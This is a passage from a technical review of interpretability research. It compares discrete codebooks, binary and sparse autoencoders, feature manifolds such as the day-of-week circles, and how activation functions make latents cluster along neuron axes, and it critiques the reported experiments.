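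Because the network computes with the codes, anyone can test a code's label by swapping that code for another. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another and checked which digit the model predicted next. Across 500 random cases, the predictions moved most of the way towards those for the new state. When the swapped codes stood for both a state and the digit after it, the predictions became almost identical to those for the new state. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer had much less effect, which suggests that several layers store the same information. These swaps need no step size, unlike the perturbations that had so little effect on Roy and colleagues' VQ-VAE.

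Tamkin and colleagues ran a similar test with topics on the Wikipedia model. They found codes that stayed active through most of a passage on football, and activated them at every word while the model wrote. The share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5 percent to 47.5 percent when they replaced one of the eight codes in each affected head, and to 95 percent when they replaced all eight. For video games, the share rose from 2.5 percent to 55 percent and then 75 percent. The measure is crude, since any text containing "game" counted as being about video games, but the codes clearly affect what the model writes about.

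Tamkin and colleagues also worry that codes can't express degree, such as how positive a review is. They suggest that a network could use several codes at once, or a different code for each level. That would preserve the information, but a researcher would have to work out which codes belong to the same scale and in what order, whereas an SAE feature's magnitude gives the order directly.

### A codebook for each dimension

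In codebook features, the unit of interpretation is a whole code vector. Disentanglement researchers have a stricter standard, that each coordinate of the latent should correspond to one property of the input, such as colour or size. Ordinary VQ-VAEs seem to do badly at this, judging by the low DCI scores of Roy and colleagues' VQ-VAE.

A VQ-VAE's quantiser does not favour coordinates that separate colour from size. If the codes and the encoder's outputs are all rotated in the same way, and the decoder undoes the rotation, the distances between them don't change. Every latent is still nearest to the same code and every reconstruction is the same, even though each coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones.

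Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, changed the form of the quantiser. Each coordinate gets its own small codebook of single numbers, and the quantiser rounds each coordinate separately:

zⱼ = the value in codebook Vⱼ nearest to the encoder's jth output

With two coordinates and five values for each, the possible latents form a grid of 25 points built from only ten learned numbers. Rotating the latents now makes a difference, because a rotated grid doesn't line up with the axes along which the quantiser rounds. Adjusting one of the ten numbers during training moves a whole row or column of the grid, whereas training a VQ-VAE can move one code and leave the rest alone. Hsu and colleagues expect this to push the decoder towards giving each value a consistent meaning, so that, for example, one value of the first coordinate always means red, whatever the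 second coordinate is.

They measure success with a score called modularity. For each coordinate, they calculate the fraction of the uncertainty about each true property of the images that the coordinate removes. They divide the largest of these fractions by their sum and rescale the result, so that 1 means the coordinate is informative about only one property and 0 means it is equally informative about all of them. Modularity is the average of this result over all coordinates. On the rendered scenes of 3DShapes, their autoencoder scored 0.99. On a companion score for whether each property is confined to one coordinate, it scored 0.53, below the 0.62 of the continuous β-TC-VAE. A property could therefore be spread over several coordinates, even though each coordinate had a clear meaning.

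Hsu and colleagues combined the quantiser with an unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that favours simple mappings, and removing either one made the results worse. Modularity and DCI are different measures, so the 0.99 isn't directly comparable with the VQ-VAE's low scores. Even so, both designs are fully discrete, and the rotation argument applies to only one of them. Whether single dimensions can be interpreted seems to depend more on how the codes are arranged than on whether there are finitely many.

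### Codes fitted to a finished model

Codebook features and latent quantisation both change the network, because its activations adapt to the codes during training. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a new network. To understand an existing model, a researcher has to leave it unchanged and fit codes to its activations after training.

The main objection to this view is that vector quantisation divides any set of vectors into cells, even a set with no groups. If latents are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantiser with two codes will place them near 0.25 and 0.75, with the border at 0.5. Inputs use both codes equally often, each code has its typical examples, and a statistical test will confirm that the examples differ. Yet 0.49 and 0.51 get different codes, although the model may treat them alike, while 0.51 and 0.99 get the same one. The codes then describe a division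 made by the quantiser, and any information that depended on the exact position is lost.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this directly in a control experiment by replacing the activations with codes and checking whether the model still worked. They froze the language models and trained only the codebooks to reproduce the activations, much as a VQ-VAE would. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia was 28 percent, compared with 46 percent when they trained the whole network. In the one-layer story model, it was 52 percent instead of 58. Training the codebooks on next-word prediction, with the model still frozen, raised the Wikipedia figure only to 31 percent. The Wikipedia test is harsh, since errors accumulate over 24 layers with 16 codebooks each. Still, the original activations evidently contained a good deal that eight codes per head couldn't express, and the good results in the earlier table depended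 on retraining the network to work without that information.

Later methods leave the model unchanged and check their codes less directly. Of these, the closest to the SAE is the autoencoder that Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. It computes a score for each dictionary vector and sets that vector's bit to 1 if the score is zero or more, and to 0 otherwise. The reconstruction is the sum of the vectors whose bit is 1, plus a constant. The training loss penalises reconstruction error, the entropy of the bits over a batch of 512 activations, and correlation between different bits. The last two penalties are meant to prevent a common fault of SAEs, in which some features are active on a large share of inputs and have no clear meaning.

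Cho and colleagues compared it with five other designs on two small Llama models. They counted how many features were active often enough to examine, had GPT-4.1 write an explanation for each, and then asked it whether further examples fitted. The interpretability score is the share that did. TopK was the steadiest of the SAEs:

| Model and layer | Active features, binary | Active features, TopK | Score, binary | Score, TopK |
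|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 5 | 3,012 | 3,531 | 0.439 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 9 | 4,675 | 3,179 | 0.394 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 11 | 5,464 | 3,417 | 0.382 | 0.452 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 14 | 6,120 | 2,702 | 0.323 | 0.418 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, layer 20 | 9,308 | 3,234 | 0.348 | 0.425 |

The binary autoencoder found more active features than the other methods everywhere except at layer 5, but its features were on average harder to explain than TopK's. Cho and colleagues suggest that it picks up complex features that are difficult to put into words, and report that its score becomes the best once they remove some of the low-scoring features. But removing the worst features would raise any method's average.

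The counts also depend heavily on the choice of ranking. A feature counts for a word only if it is among the strongest for that word, and bits have no strength, so Cho and colleagues rank them by how unusual they are. If a feature is on for 1 percent of inputs, it ranks high when on and very low when off. Ranking brings back the kind of cut-off that discrete codes were supposed to make unnecessary. When Cho and colleagues rescaled the activations of a standard SAE before ranking them, its count rose from 1,914 to 3,161 at layer 9 but fell from 2,065 to 744 at layer 11.

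Their results also give some idea of how much graded information a one-bit feature loses. In a variant, they combine several bits into one number before decoding, so that a feature can have 4, 8 or 16 levels. With four bits per feature, the reconstruction error at layer 11 fell by 40 percent and the number of active features dropped from 5,464 to 2,841. Cho and colleagues argue that the one-bit version splits a continuous attribute into several on/off features, which the extra bits merge again. If so, the large feature counts in the table are partly due to counting the same attribute several times.

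They did test the model's behaviour, but with a steering vector. They compared the bits for movie-review prompts containing eight worked examples with those for prompts containing none, kept the 256 features that differed most, and added the corresponding vector to prompts without examples. This improved the model's accuracy more than vectors built with SAEs did. Each feature's weight in the vector is the difference between how often its bit was on in the two sets, so the weights are continuous. The experiment supports the choice of dictionary vectors, but doesn't show that it is enough for each feature to be either on or off.

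Garg and colleagues go further and assign each word's activation a single code. Their method takes an activation from layer 8 of a language model, replaces it with one of 400 codes, and trains a decoder to predict the activation at layer 12. The codes are meant to capture whatever persists across the layers. During training, the quantiser picks at random among the five nearest codes, favouring nearer ones, which keeps more of the codebook in use. However, the decoder also receives the encoder's output from before the quantiser, so a good prediction of layer 12 doesn't prove that the codes contain the information needed to make it.

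To test the codes, Garg and colleagues found the most influential word in each text and removed the direction of its code from the vector representing the whole text. They then measured how accurately a separate small classifier, trained on the unaltered vectors, predicted the label. A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to mean a more important concept. For film reviews with the model RoBERTa, accuracy was 8 percent after removing the code's direction, 63 percent after removing that of a cluster centre from conventional clustering, and 23 or 87 percent after removing that of the strongest feature of an SAE, depending on the SAE's size. The cross-layer codes had the lowest accuracy in three of the four comparisons that included all the methods, and clustering had the lowest in the fourth.

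An accuracy of 8 percent is far below the roughly 50 percent that guessing between two labels would give. Reversing the classifier's answers would make it 92 percent accurate, so the vectors still contained the label. Removing the direction had pushed them to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The direction therefore strongly affects this classifier, but the classifier is not part of the language model. Taking only the strongest feature also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, since they are designed to divide a vector's content among many features.

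A small human study gives better support for the claim that codes are easy to read. For each of 19 film reviews, Garg and colleagues showed 14 participants word clouds of words that shared a code and asked them to guess whether the model had judged the review positive or negative. Participants guessed correctly 78 percent of the time with codes and 54 percent with clusters, which is hardly better than chance.

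Much the same group later dropped the cross-layer design. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) fits a codebook of 400 codes to activations from a model's last layer and describes each code by the words assigned to it. The clearest benefit is lower memory use. With 500,000 activations, the method took nine minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while k-means, the standard fast clustering method, took seven minutes and 17.5 gigabytes. Hierarchical clustering used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets.

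Yu and colleagues remove a concept's direction from the activation that determines the answer and measure how much the language model's confidence changes. Their codes caused the largest change in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These comparisons can't settle whether discreteness helps, because K-means also assigns every activation to one of a finite number of groups.

The comparison with SAEs is more relevant, and its result depends on how one uses the SAE. On toxic comments with a Qwen model, removing a code's direction changed confidence by 0.30. When Yu and colleagues treated the SAE like a codebook, grouping words by their strongest feature and removing the group's average direction, the change was only 0.09. Switching off the five strongest SAE features directly changed confidence by 0.33. On news articles, removing a code's direction had a larger effect than switching off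 the five features with Qwen (0.44 compared with 0.21), but a smaller one with a Gemma model (0.18 compared with 0.23). All these tests remove only one direction or a few features from the activation, so they show whether the removed part matters to the model, but not whether the code could replace the whole activation.

Simple codes make further analysis easy. The forum post *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* describes a VQ-VAE trained on activations from GPT-2 small for 1,000 prompts. Half of the prompts required the model to work out which of two people had received something, and the other half were initially random text from the internet. Each prompt became a sequence of 13 codes, one for the embedding and one for each of the 12 layers. A decision tree, which classifies using a series of yes/no questions, distinguished the two kinds of prompt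 with 93 percent accuracy after two questions, and with 100 percent accuracy after at most six questions about whether particular codes were present. The questions point to specific layers and codes, which is a useful start for finding the mechanism. But sentences built from a template are easy to distinguish from random text, and a plot of the last layer's original activations already showed a straight line separating the two groups, so a linear probe would probably have done just as well.

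Liu's study of the video model V-JEPA 2 is the purest example of counting codes. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the latents of hidden parts of a video and has no decoder to turn them back into pictures. Liu froze the model, used it to encode 48 short videos as about 75,000 latents, and fitted a codebook of eight codes to them without using labels. Since the model can't adapt to the codebook and the codebook is fitted without labels, Liu argues that any link between codes and actions must come from the model. Code counts differed significantly in all three pairs of actions, with p-values of about 0.0001 for archery against bowling and for kite flying against high jumping, and below 10⁻¹⁰ for marching against archery.

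The differences behind these p-values are small. Five of the eight codes were in use, and the same code was the most common for every action. It was the main code for all the archery videos and about 90 percent of the bowling videos, a difference of one video, since there were ten of each kind. A chi-squared test gives the reported p-value if it counts each video sixteen times. If it counts each video once, a difference of one video in ten is well within chance, and even the difference between marching and archery, three videos in ten, gives a p-value of about 0.2. Liu concedes that the tests treat parts of the same video as independent observations and that the real sample size is closer to the number of videos.

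Liu also concedes that the quantiser may be imposing boundaries on a smooth distribution, and suggests checking this by analysing the latents directly. The results depended heavily on the set-up. In two of the three training settings, nearly all latents shared one code, and averaging the latents within each frame made the difference between archery and bowling disappear. Liu thinks the five actions occupy largely the same region of the latent space and differ by degree, without sharp boundaries. If that is right, a codebook describes this model's latents poorly, even though its codes are easy to count.

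## The view that continuous structure is the harder case for sparse autoencoders

An SAE's dictionary is a finite list, like a codebook, so an SAE can have the same trouble representing smooth differences. If a concept is either present or absent, one dictionary vector is enough to represent it. But there is no right number of vectors for the time of day or the hue of a colour, and an SAE that divides such a quantity among several features may hide that those features belong together. Researchers who take this view think that, contrary to the worry about discrete latents, SAEs are less suited to continuous structure, because they handle separate concepts best.

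A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can capture a continuous quantity if the model represents it along a straight line. If temperature were represented this way, one feature's magnitude could track it, or two features' magnitudes if the line ran through zero, since SAE activations can't be negative. A single direction isn't enough when the quantity follows a curve. Hue, for example, runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and a straight line can't represent that loop because it never returns to its starting point. Interpretability researchers call such a curve, or a curved surface, a manifold.

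### Days and months on circles

The best-known manifolds in language models are the circles for days of the week and months of the year. A cloud of points in a plane may be just two ordinary features side by side, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and breeds of dog exclude one another, so both examples are reducible. A circle is not reducible, because its two coordinates are nearly always both nonzero, and knowing one leaves only two possible values for the other.

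Engels and colleagues' method for finding such features relies on a side effect of sparsity. Two dictionary vectors can span a circle, but both would have to be active at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE is therefore likely to learn many vectors spread around the circle, with small angles between neighbours. Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity. They then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and scored how irreducible each result was. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Few of the other high-scoring clusters had an obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether their method missed some features of this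 kind or whether such features are rare.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. They then fitted a linear map from the activations to points on a circle, with day number α at (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), moved the activation to another day's point, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a question about the other day. When they tried points throughout the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have a circle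 without being able to calculate with it.

The SAE had found the right plane, even though no single feature described the whole circle. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the activation within the SAE's plane put the new day ahead by an average of 2.01 logits (the model's raw scores), compared with 2.58 for the directly fitted map. When the researchers applied the same two maps to layer 6, the SAE's map still gave a lead of 2.32, while the directly fitted map had almost no effect.

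The days of the week are an awkward example of continuity, though, because their activations show emergent clustering at the seven corners of a heptagon. Activations fall between the corners only when the text specifies an intermediate time. In Mistral, the activation for "very early on Tuesday" lies towards Monday, and the one for "very late on Tuesday" lies towards Wednesday.

### One circle, two descriptions

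Suppose a model represents the position of a clock hand as h = (cos θ, sin θ), and every angle θ is equally common. An SAE can reproduce the circle exactly with two dictionary vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), if its constant offset is (−1, −1):

h = (−1, −1) + (1 + cos θ)(1, 0) + (1 + sin θ)(0, 1)

The offset is there because SAE weights can't be negative. Without it, the SAE would need four vectors, two for each axis.

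Another SAE has eight vectors, at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. Each feature is active only within 22.5° of its vector, and its weight is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the point.

| Angle of the hand | Point | Weights with two vectors | Active feature with eight vectors | Its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | 2.00 and 1.00 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | 1.94 and 1.34 | 0° | 0.94 |
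| 25° | (0.91, 0.42) | 1.91 and 1.42 | 45° | 0.94 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.71 and 1.71 | 45° | 1.00 |
| 70° | (0.34, 0.94) | 1.34 and 1.94 | 90° | 0.94 |

The weights change smoothly with two vectors, but with eight, one feature replaces another between 20° and 25°, and the reconstruction jumps by 0.72 although the point moves by only 0.09. The active feature's magnitude is 0.94 at both 20° and −20°, so it doesn't show which side of the vector the point is on. The SAE with eight vectors still explains 95 percent of the variance and rarely has more than one active feature. Someone who looked only at which features were active would report eight separate states, although the data have none.

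The jump disappears if the arcs overlap. When each feature can be active within 45° of its vector, two features are active at almost every point. At 20°, giving those two features weights of 0.60 and 0.48 reproduces the point exactly.

Making the latents discrete would not help. If a quantiser allowed only 360 points on the circle, one for each degree, the two SAEs would behave much as before, because the difficulty comes from having many values along a curve. Whether the number of values is finite makes little difference.

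*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) trained SAEs on this kind of circle. With 4, 8 or 24 vectors, each feature became active on one arc. Adding vectors lowered the training loss slightly, because the sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights, and that sum falls as vectors are added. For an exact reconstruction from evenly spaced unit vectors, it averages 1.27 with four vectors and 1.05 with eight, and it can never fall below 1.

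Small gains of this kind could use up much of a dictionary. A second vector doesn't help an SAE represent a concept that is simply present or absent, but each extra vector may slightly improve how it represents a common manifold, at the expense of rarer concepts. In a simulation with one common manifold and many on/off features, Michaud and colleagues found that an SAE with 100 million vectors could discover as few as 3 million features. This happens only if the benefit of extra vectors fades more slowly than features become rarer, and they couldn't establish whether real SAEs meet that condition. More encouragingly, the SAEs in their toy experiments stopped benefiting after about two vectors per dimension, or four for a circle, when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle.

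Manifolds with more dimensions take more vectors to cover. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that language models arrange objects in the night sky on a sphere, even when the prompts give only the objects' names. Covering a sphere would take at least 27 round patches, each as wide as one of the eight arcs.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turned these possibilities into definitions. They treat an activation as a sum of points, each from one of a few manifolds. An SAE *captures* a manifold globally if the same small set S of features reconstructs every point m on it to within a precision ε:

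‖m − (the sum of aᵢdᵢ over the features in S)‖ ≤ ε

S may contain at most as many features as the manifold spans dimensions, which is two for a circle. In local *tiling*, different features cover different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this *shattering* when the stretches hardly overlap, as with the eight arcs. In *dilution*, several features are active at each point, these groups overlap heavily from one point to the next, and no small set of features is enough for the whole manifold.

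They also proved that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose the manifold spans k dimensions, k of the dictionary vectors span the same dimensions, and the absolute cosine similarity between any two vectors in the dictionary is less than 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most λ, an idealised version of it captures the manifold to a precision of order λ. For a circle, the limit is 1/3, so any two vectors must be at least 70.5° apart. Eight vectors spaced 45° apart fail this condition, as does any dictionary with a pair of near-duplicates. The idealised version also chooses its weights with a search procedure that can make them negative, whereas a real SAE uses its trained encoder. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training leads to capture.

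Bhalla and colleagues looked for capture in synthetic data built from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was the sum of points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 vectors and between 3 and 25 active features. Capture was best at about four active features. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared features, and many more led to dilution. Even at its best, capture can't have been complete, because four active features allow only one for each of the four manifolds, and a circle needs two.

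They studied nine concepts in a real model, at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including colour, temperature, age, days and years. Many of these formed visible curves. Moving an activation along the temperature curve gradually changed the words the model used to describe the weather, so the curves affect behaviour. The researchers trained 25 SAEs of five types (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens, with about 33,000 or 66,000 vectors each. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

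None of the SAE types captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as features were added, well past the number of dimensions it spans, and individual features covered only parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. This conflicts with the encouraging toy result of Michaud and colleagues. The circles in GPT-2 vary in distance from the centre, so they should have been easy to capture. The results may differ because the toy SAEs had only one shape to learn.

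Not every fragment is a defect. Most of the SAEs had features for the decade and others for the last digit of a year, each active once every ten years. People also divide years this way, and the labels are accurate. The weather features in an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* are harder to judge. One responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. They could cover two sections of a curve, or two halves of a straight scale with zero in the middle, which any SAE with non-negative weights has to split.

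Tiling causes more trouble for steering than for reading. In the clock example, suppose a researcher wants to turn the hand from 0° to 90° and adds the 90° vector. The result is (1, 1), which is at 45° and 41 percent too far from the centre. Adding more of the vector turns the hand further but also moves the point further off the circle, where the model may respond unpredictably. To stay on the circle, the researcher also has to reduce the 0° feature, which requires knowing that the two features describe the same circle.

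### Grouping features afterwards

Defenders of SAEs reply that tiles are still useful if researchers can work out which ones belong together. In the best example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million features and found ten that were each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once.

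The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 percent of their variance. The ten features reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature vectors, so their overlapping magnitudes together preserve positions that no single feature specifies. The model also uses the curve. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

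Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned what to look for from the features. A linear probe predicts the character count so accurately (R² = 0.985) that a researcher who relied on it might never have noticed the curve. But describing one smooth quantity with ten features and all their interactions makes the explanation longer, which they call a "complexity tax". They could simplify the explanation because they could count the characters in any text and so plot the curve directly. With a less familiar concept, researchers may not know what to plot.

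Bhalla and colleagues therefore tried to group features without knowing the concept. They recorded only whether each feature was active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of gᵢsᵢ)

Here gᵢ reflects how often feature i is active. After allowing for all the other features, Jᵢⱼ is positive if i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that jointly capture a manifold should have positive values of J, while tiles that hardly overlap should have negative ones. In both cases the values are far from zero, so the features form a recognisable group.

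They compared this with four other measures, using the top three features each for colours, days and temperature. J and the simpler probability that one feature is active given another separated the three groups best. Cosine similarity failed to separate them, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find their circles. The test may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage, because choosing three features from a larger set could break a chain of similar vectors. For example, the eight clock vectors form a chain in which neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but if only every other vector is included, neighbours are at right angles and their similarity is zero.

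When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a whole SAE, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one they hadn't known about, for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. These results are good evidence that grouping can work, and the method needs only the on/off part of the SAE's output. However, the groups are least distinct under dilution, the condition they found in real SAEs, because dilution mixes positive and negative values of J. They describe grouping as a workaround until better tools exist.

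In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built one such tool, an autoencoder that groups its vectors into blocks during training. It selects whole blocks, and the weights within an active block can take any value, including negative ones. On synthetic manifolds, one block recovered between 93 and 97 percent of a manifold's variance, compared with 53 percent for a TopK SAE. But the SAE's "block" in this test may have been a single vector, as it is elsewhere in the study, and a single vector cannot explain more than half the variance of a circle.

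The results on real image models are more informative. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, earlier researchers found neurons and SAE features that each detect curves at a narrow range of orientations, whereas a single block covered all the orientations. In the image model DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, so most of the concepts they found were neither single directions nor very complicated. Fel and colleagues doubt that the same design would suit language or video without changes.

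A model may also ignore a curve that is plainly visible in its activations. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The numbers lie on a curve in layer 13, but changing the activation along one straight direction was enough to change the answer. The model copies the first number to the position of the second and adds the two:

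x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and each function f converts a number into a distance along the corresponding direction. In this plane, a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. A single feature of varying magnitude could therefore represent each number for this task, whereas the questions about weekdays depend on an angle, which takes two dimensions to express.

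## Whether ordinary autoencoders form discrete latents on their own

Autoencoder latents may also cluster during ordinary training, without a quantiser, and this would be harder to spot than discreteness that a quantiser imposes. Bird's position paper *Isotropic Deep Learning* (2025) argues that they do, because of the activation function, the non-linear function a network applies between its layers. Networks nearly always apply it to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from all other directions in the latent space. Bird hypothesises that training gathers latents around these axes, or around the diagonals between them, even if the data vary smoothly. The paper proposes building networks from functions that treat every direction alike.

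### How an activation function singles out the axes

Bird's main comparison is between two versions of tanh, a function that barely changes small numbers and squashes large ones towards 1 or −1. For a latent z with coordinates z₁, z₂ and so on, they are:

standard: f(z) = (tanh z₁, tanh z₂, …)

isotropic: f(z) = tanh(‖z‖) · z/‖z‖

The isotropic version squashes the vector's length and keeps its direction. The two agree on the axes but not elsewhere:

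| Latent | Its angle | Standard tanh | Angle after | Isotropic tanh | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0° | (0.96, 0) | 0° | (0.96, 0) | 0° |
| (2, 1) | 27° | (0.96, 0.76) | 38° | (0.87, 0.44) | 27° |
| (2, 2) | 45° | (0.96, 0.96) | 45° | (0.70, 0.70) | 45° |

Standard tanh turns the vector (2, 1) towards the diagonal. Its outputs fill a square, while those of isotropic tanh fill a disc. Swapping two coordinates or flipping a sign has the same effect before or after standard tanh, so the pattern repeats in every quadrant.

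The activation function also affects how the layers before it learn, because the gradient passes through it during training. Standard tanh multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the slope of tanh at that coordinate of the latent. For a latent at (2, 1), the slopes are 0.07 and 0.42, so a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.07, 0.42), which points almost along the second axis. Isotropic tanh also changes the gradient's direction, but the amount depends only on the latent's length and the angle between the latent and the gradient, so it doesn't favor any axis.

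Bird suggests that the uneven bending creates attractors, which should repeat from quadrant to quadrant as the function does. This explains why the positions of clusters would depend on the axes if clusters formed. It doesn't show that they form or predict whether they will lie on the axes or on the diagonals, which Bird says depends on the particular function.

### Rotating the axes

The best evidence that activation functions are responsible comes from an earlier experiment in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025), which applied tanh along axes rotated away from the neurons. Latents would follow the rotated axes if the activation function was the cause, but stay around individual neurons if something else was.

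To find out, he took two of the rotated axes and rotated a probe direction through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle he measured the share of latents within about 26° of the probe, and he repeated this for every pair of axes. If latents gather around the axes, this share peaks each time the probe passes an axis.

In an autoencoder for handwritten digits with 24 latent neurons, such peaks appeared only after training. They reached around 90 percent of the images in some planes but stayed near zero in many others, so the latents favoured only some of the axes. In a similar network with ten latent neurons, sweeping between random axes gave no signal, and sweeping between the neurons' own axes gave only a small bump. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether latents line up with neurons. These results suggest that when they do, it is because the network applies its activation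 function there.

Bird also tried activation functions with evenly spaced special directions, one more than the space has dimensions. Latents in the small networks lay between those directions, while latents in the larger networks gathered around them. Both patterns depend on the activation function, so he reasonably counts both in favour of his hypothesis, though accepting either outcome makes the hypothesis easier to confirm.

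Some of the directions also seemed meaningful. Along one axis in an autoencoder trained on CIFAR photographs, ships and aeroplanes had negative values while frogs and horses had positive ones. Bird interprets this axis as separating sky and water from woodland. He picked these examples by hand and calls them preliminary.

### Removing the axes

Rotating the axes shows where latents gather, but not whether they would spread out smoothly without any special axes. Bird tested this by replacing standard tanh with isotropic tanh. His simplest autoencoder multiplies an image's 3,072 pixel values by a matrix and adds a constant to get a latent with 18 coordinates. The decoder applies the activation function, then uses a second matrix to get back to 3,072 values. Bird read the latents before the activation function, so the square shape of its output could not explain any clusters. He trained five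 networks with each function on CIFAR for up to 125 passes through the data, keeping everything else the same.

Nobody can look at 18 dimensions directly, so he devised the privileged-plane projective method:

1. Choose two axes. With 18 neurons there are 153 pairs.
2. Split each latent v into a part v∥ that lies in the plane of the two axes and a part perpendicular to it.
3. Keep the latent if ‖v∥‖ / ‖v‖ is above 0.75, which means that it lies within about 41° of the plane.
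4. Plot its two coordinates in the plane, and overlay the plots for all the pairs.

For example, the latent (3, 2, 1), with the other 15 coordinates at zero, has length 3.74. Its projection onto the plane of the first two axes has length 3.61, which is 0.96 of the full length, so the method plots it at (3, 2). Its projection onto the plane of the second and third axes has only 0.60 of the full length, so the method leaves it out of that plot.

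With standard tanh, the latents were diffuse early in training, then narrowed into dense beams along the axes or diagonals. With isotropic tanh, the plots stayed roughly circular. The number of points that passed the threshold rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with standard tanh but stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. The beams from standard tanh were sharper in networks with 24 and 32 latent neurons. In some networks with 12, the latents seemed to avoid the axes instead.

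Bird also trained deeper autoencoders, with three latent layers, and examined the layer before the first activation function. Standard tanh again produced narrow beams, and in four of the five networks these drifted during training and settled on the axes. Some isotropic networks now formed clusters too, but in directions unrelated to the axes. Bird thinks these clusters reflect the images or the task. If so, removing the special axes removes only one of the causes of clustering.

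Tanh flattens out at large values, which could be the real reason for the beams. Bird therefore repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, so it never flattens out. Latents before the first activation function usually formed two opposite beams along a single diagonal. The isotropic version, which shrinks vectors according to their length, gave smoother plots, although in one comparison they were more clumped than the isotropic tanh plots.

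He then built two variants of Leaky-ReLU that treat positive and negative values alike, as tanh does. Networks using these variants mostly produced beams along the axes, and resembled tanh networks more than ordinary Leaky-ReLU networks. This is good evidence for his claim that a function's symmetry predicts the pattern better than its shape does.

### How much the plots can show

The count of 200,000 does not establish Bird's conclusion that a great majority of latents line up with the beams. It is more than three times the number of images because the method counts a latent once for every plane it lies near. A latent with over three quarters of its length along one axis lies near all 17 planes that contain that axis, and no latent can be counted more than 17 times. About 11,800 latents, or a fifth of the images, could therefore produce the whole count, so the true share could be anywhere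 from a fifth to all of them.

The beams also look narrower in the overlaid plot than they are in the full space, where a sharp beam may be a fairly wide cone. For example, if a latent lies 37° from an axis and its other 17 coordinates are equal in size, it appears about 10° from the axis, because each plot shows only one of those 17 coordinates.

The count for the isotropic networks is also puzzling. If latents pointed in all directions equally, the chance of passing the threshold for a given plane would be

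(1 − 0.75²)⁸ ≈ 0.0013

For 60,000 images and 153 planes, that gives about 12,000 points, but Bird found about 2,000. The isotropic latents evidently did not point in all directions equally, and many may have been concentrated away from the planes, where the method can't detect them. A tight cluster in a random direction has at most about a one in five chance of appearing in any of the plots.

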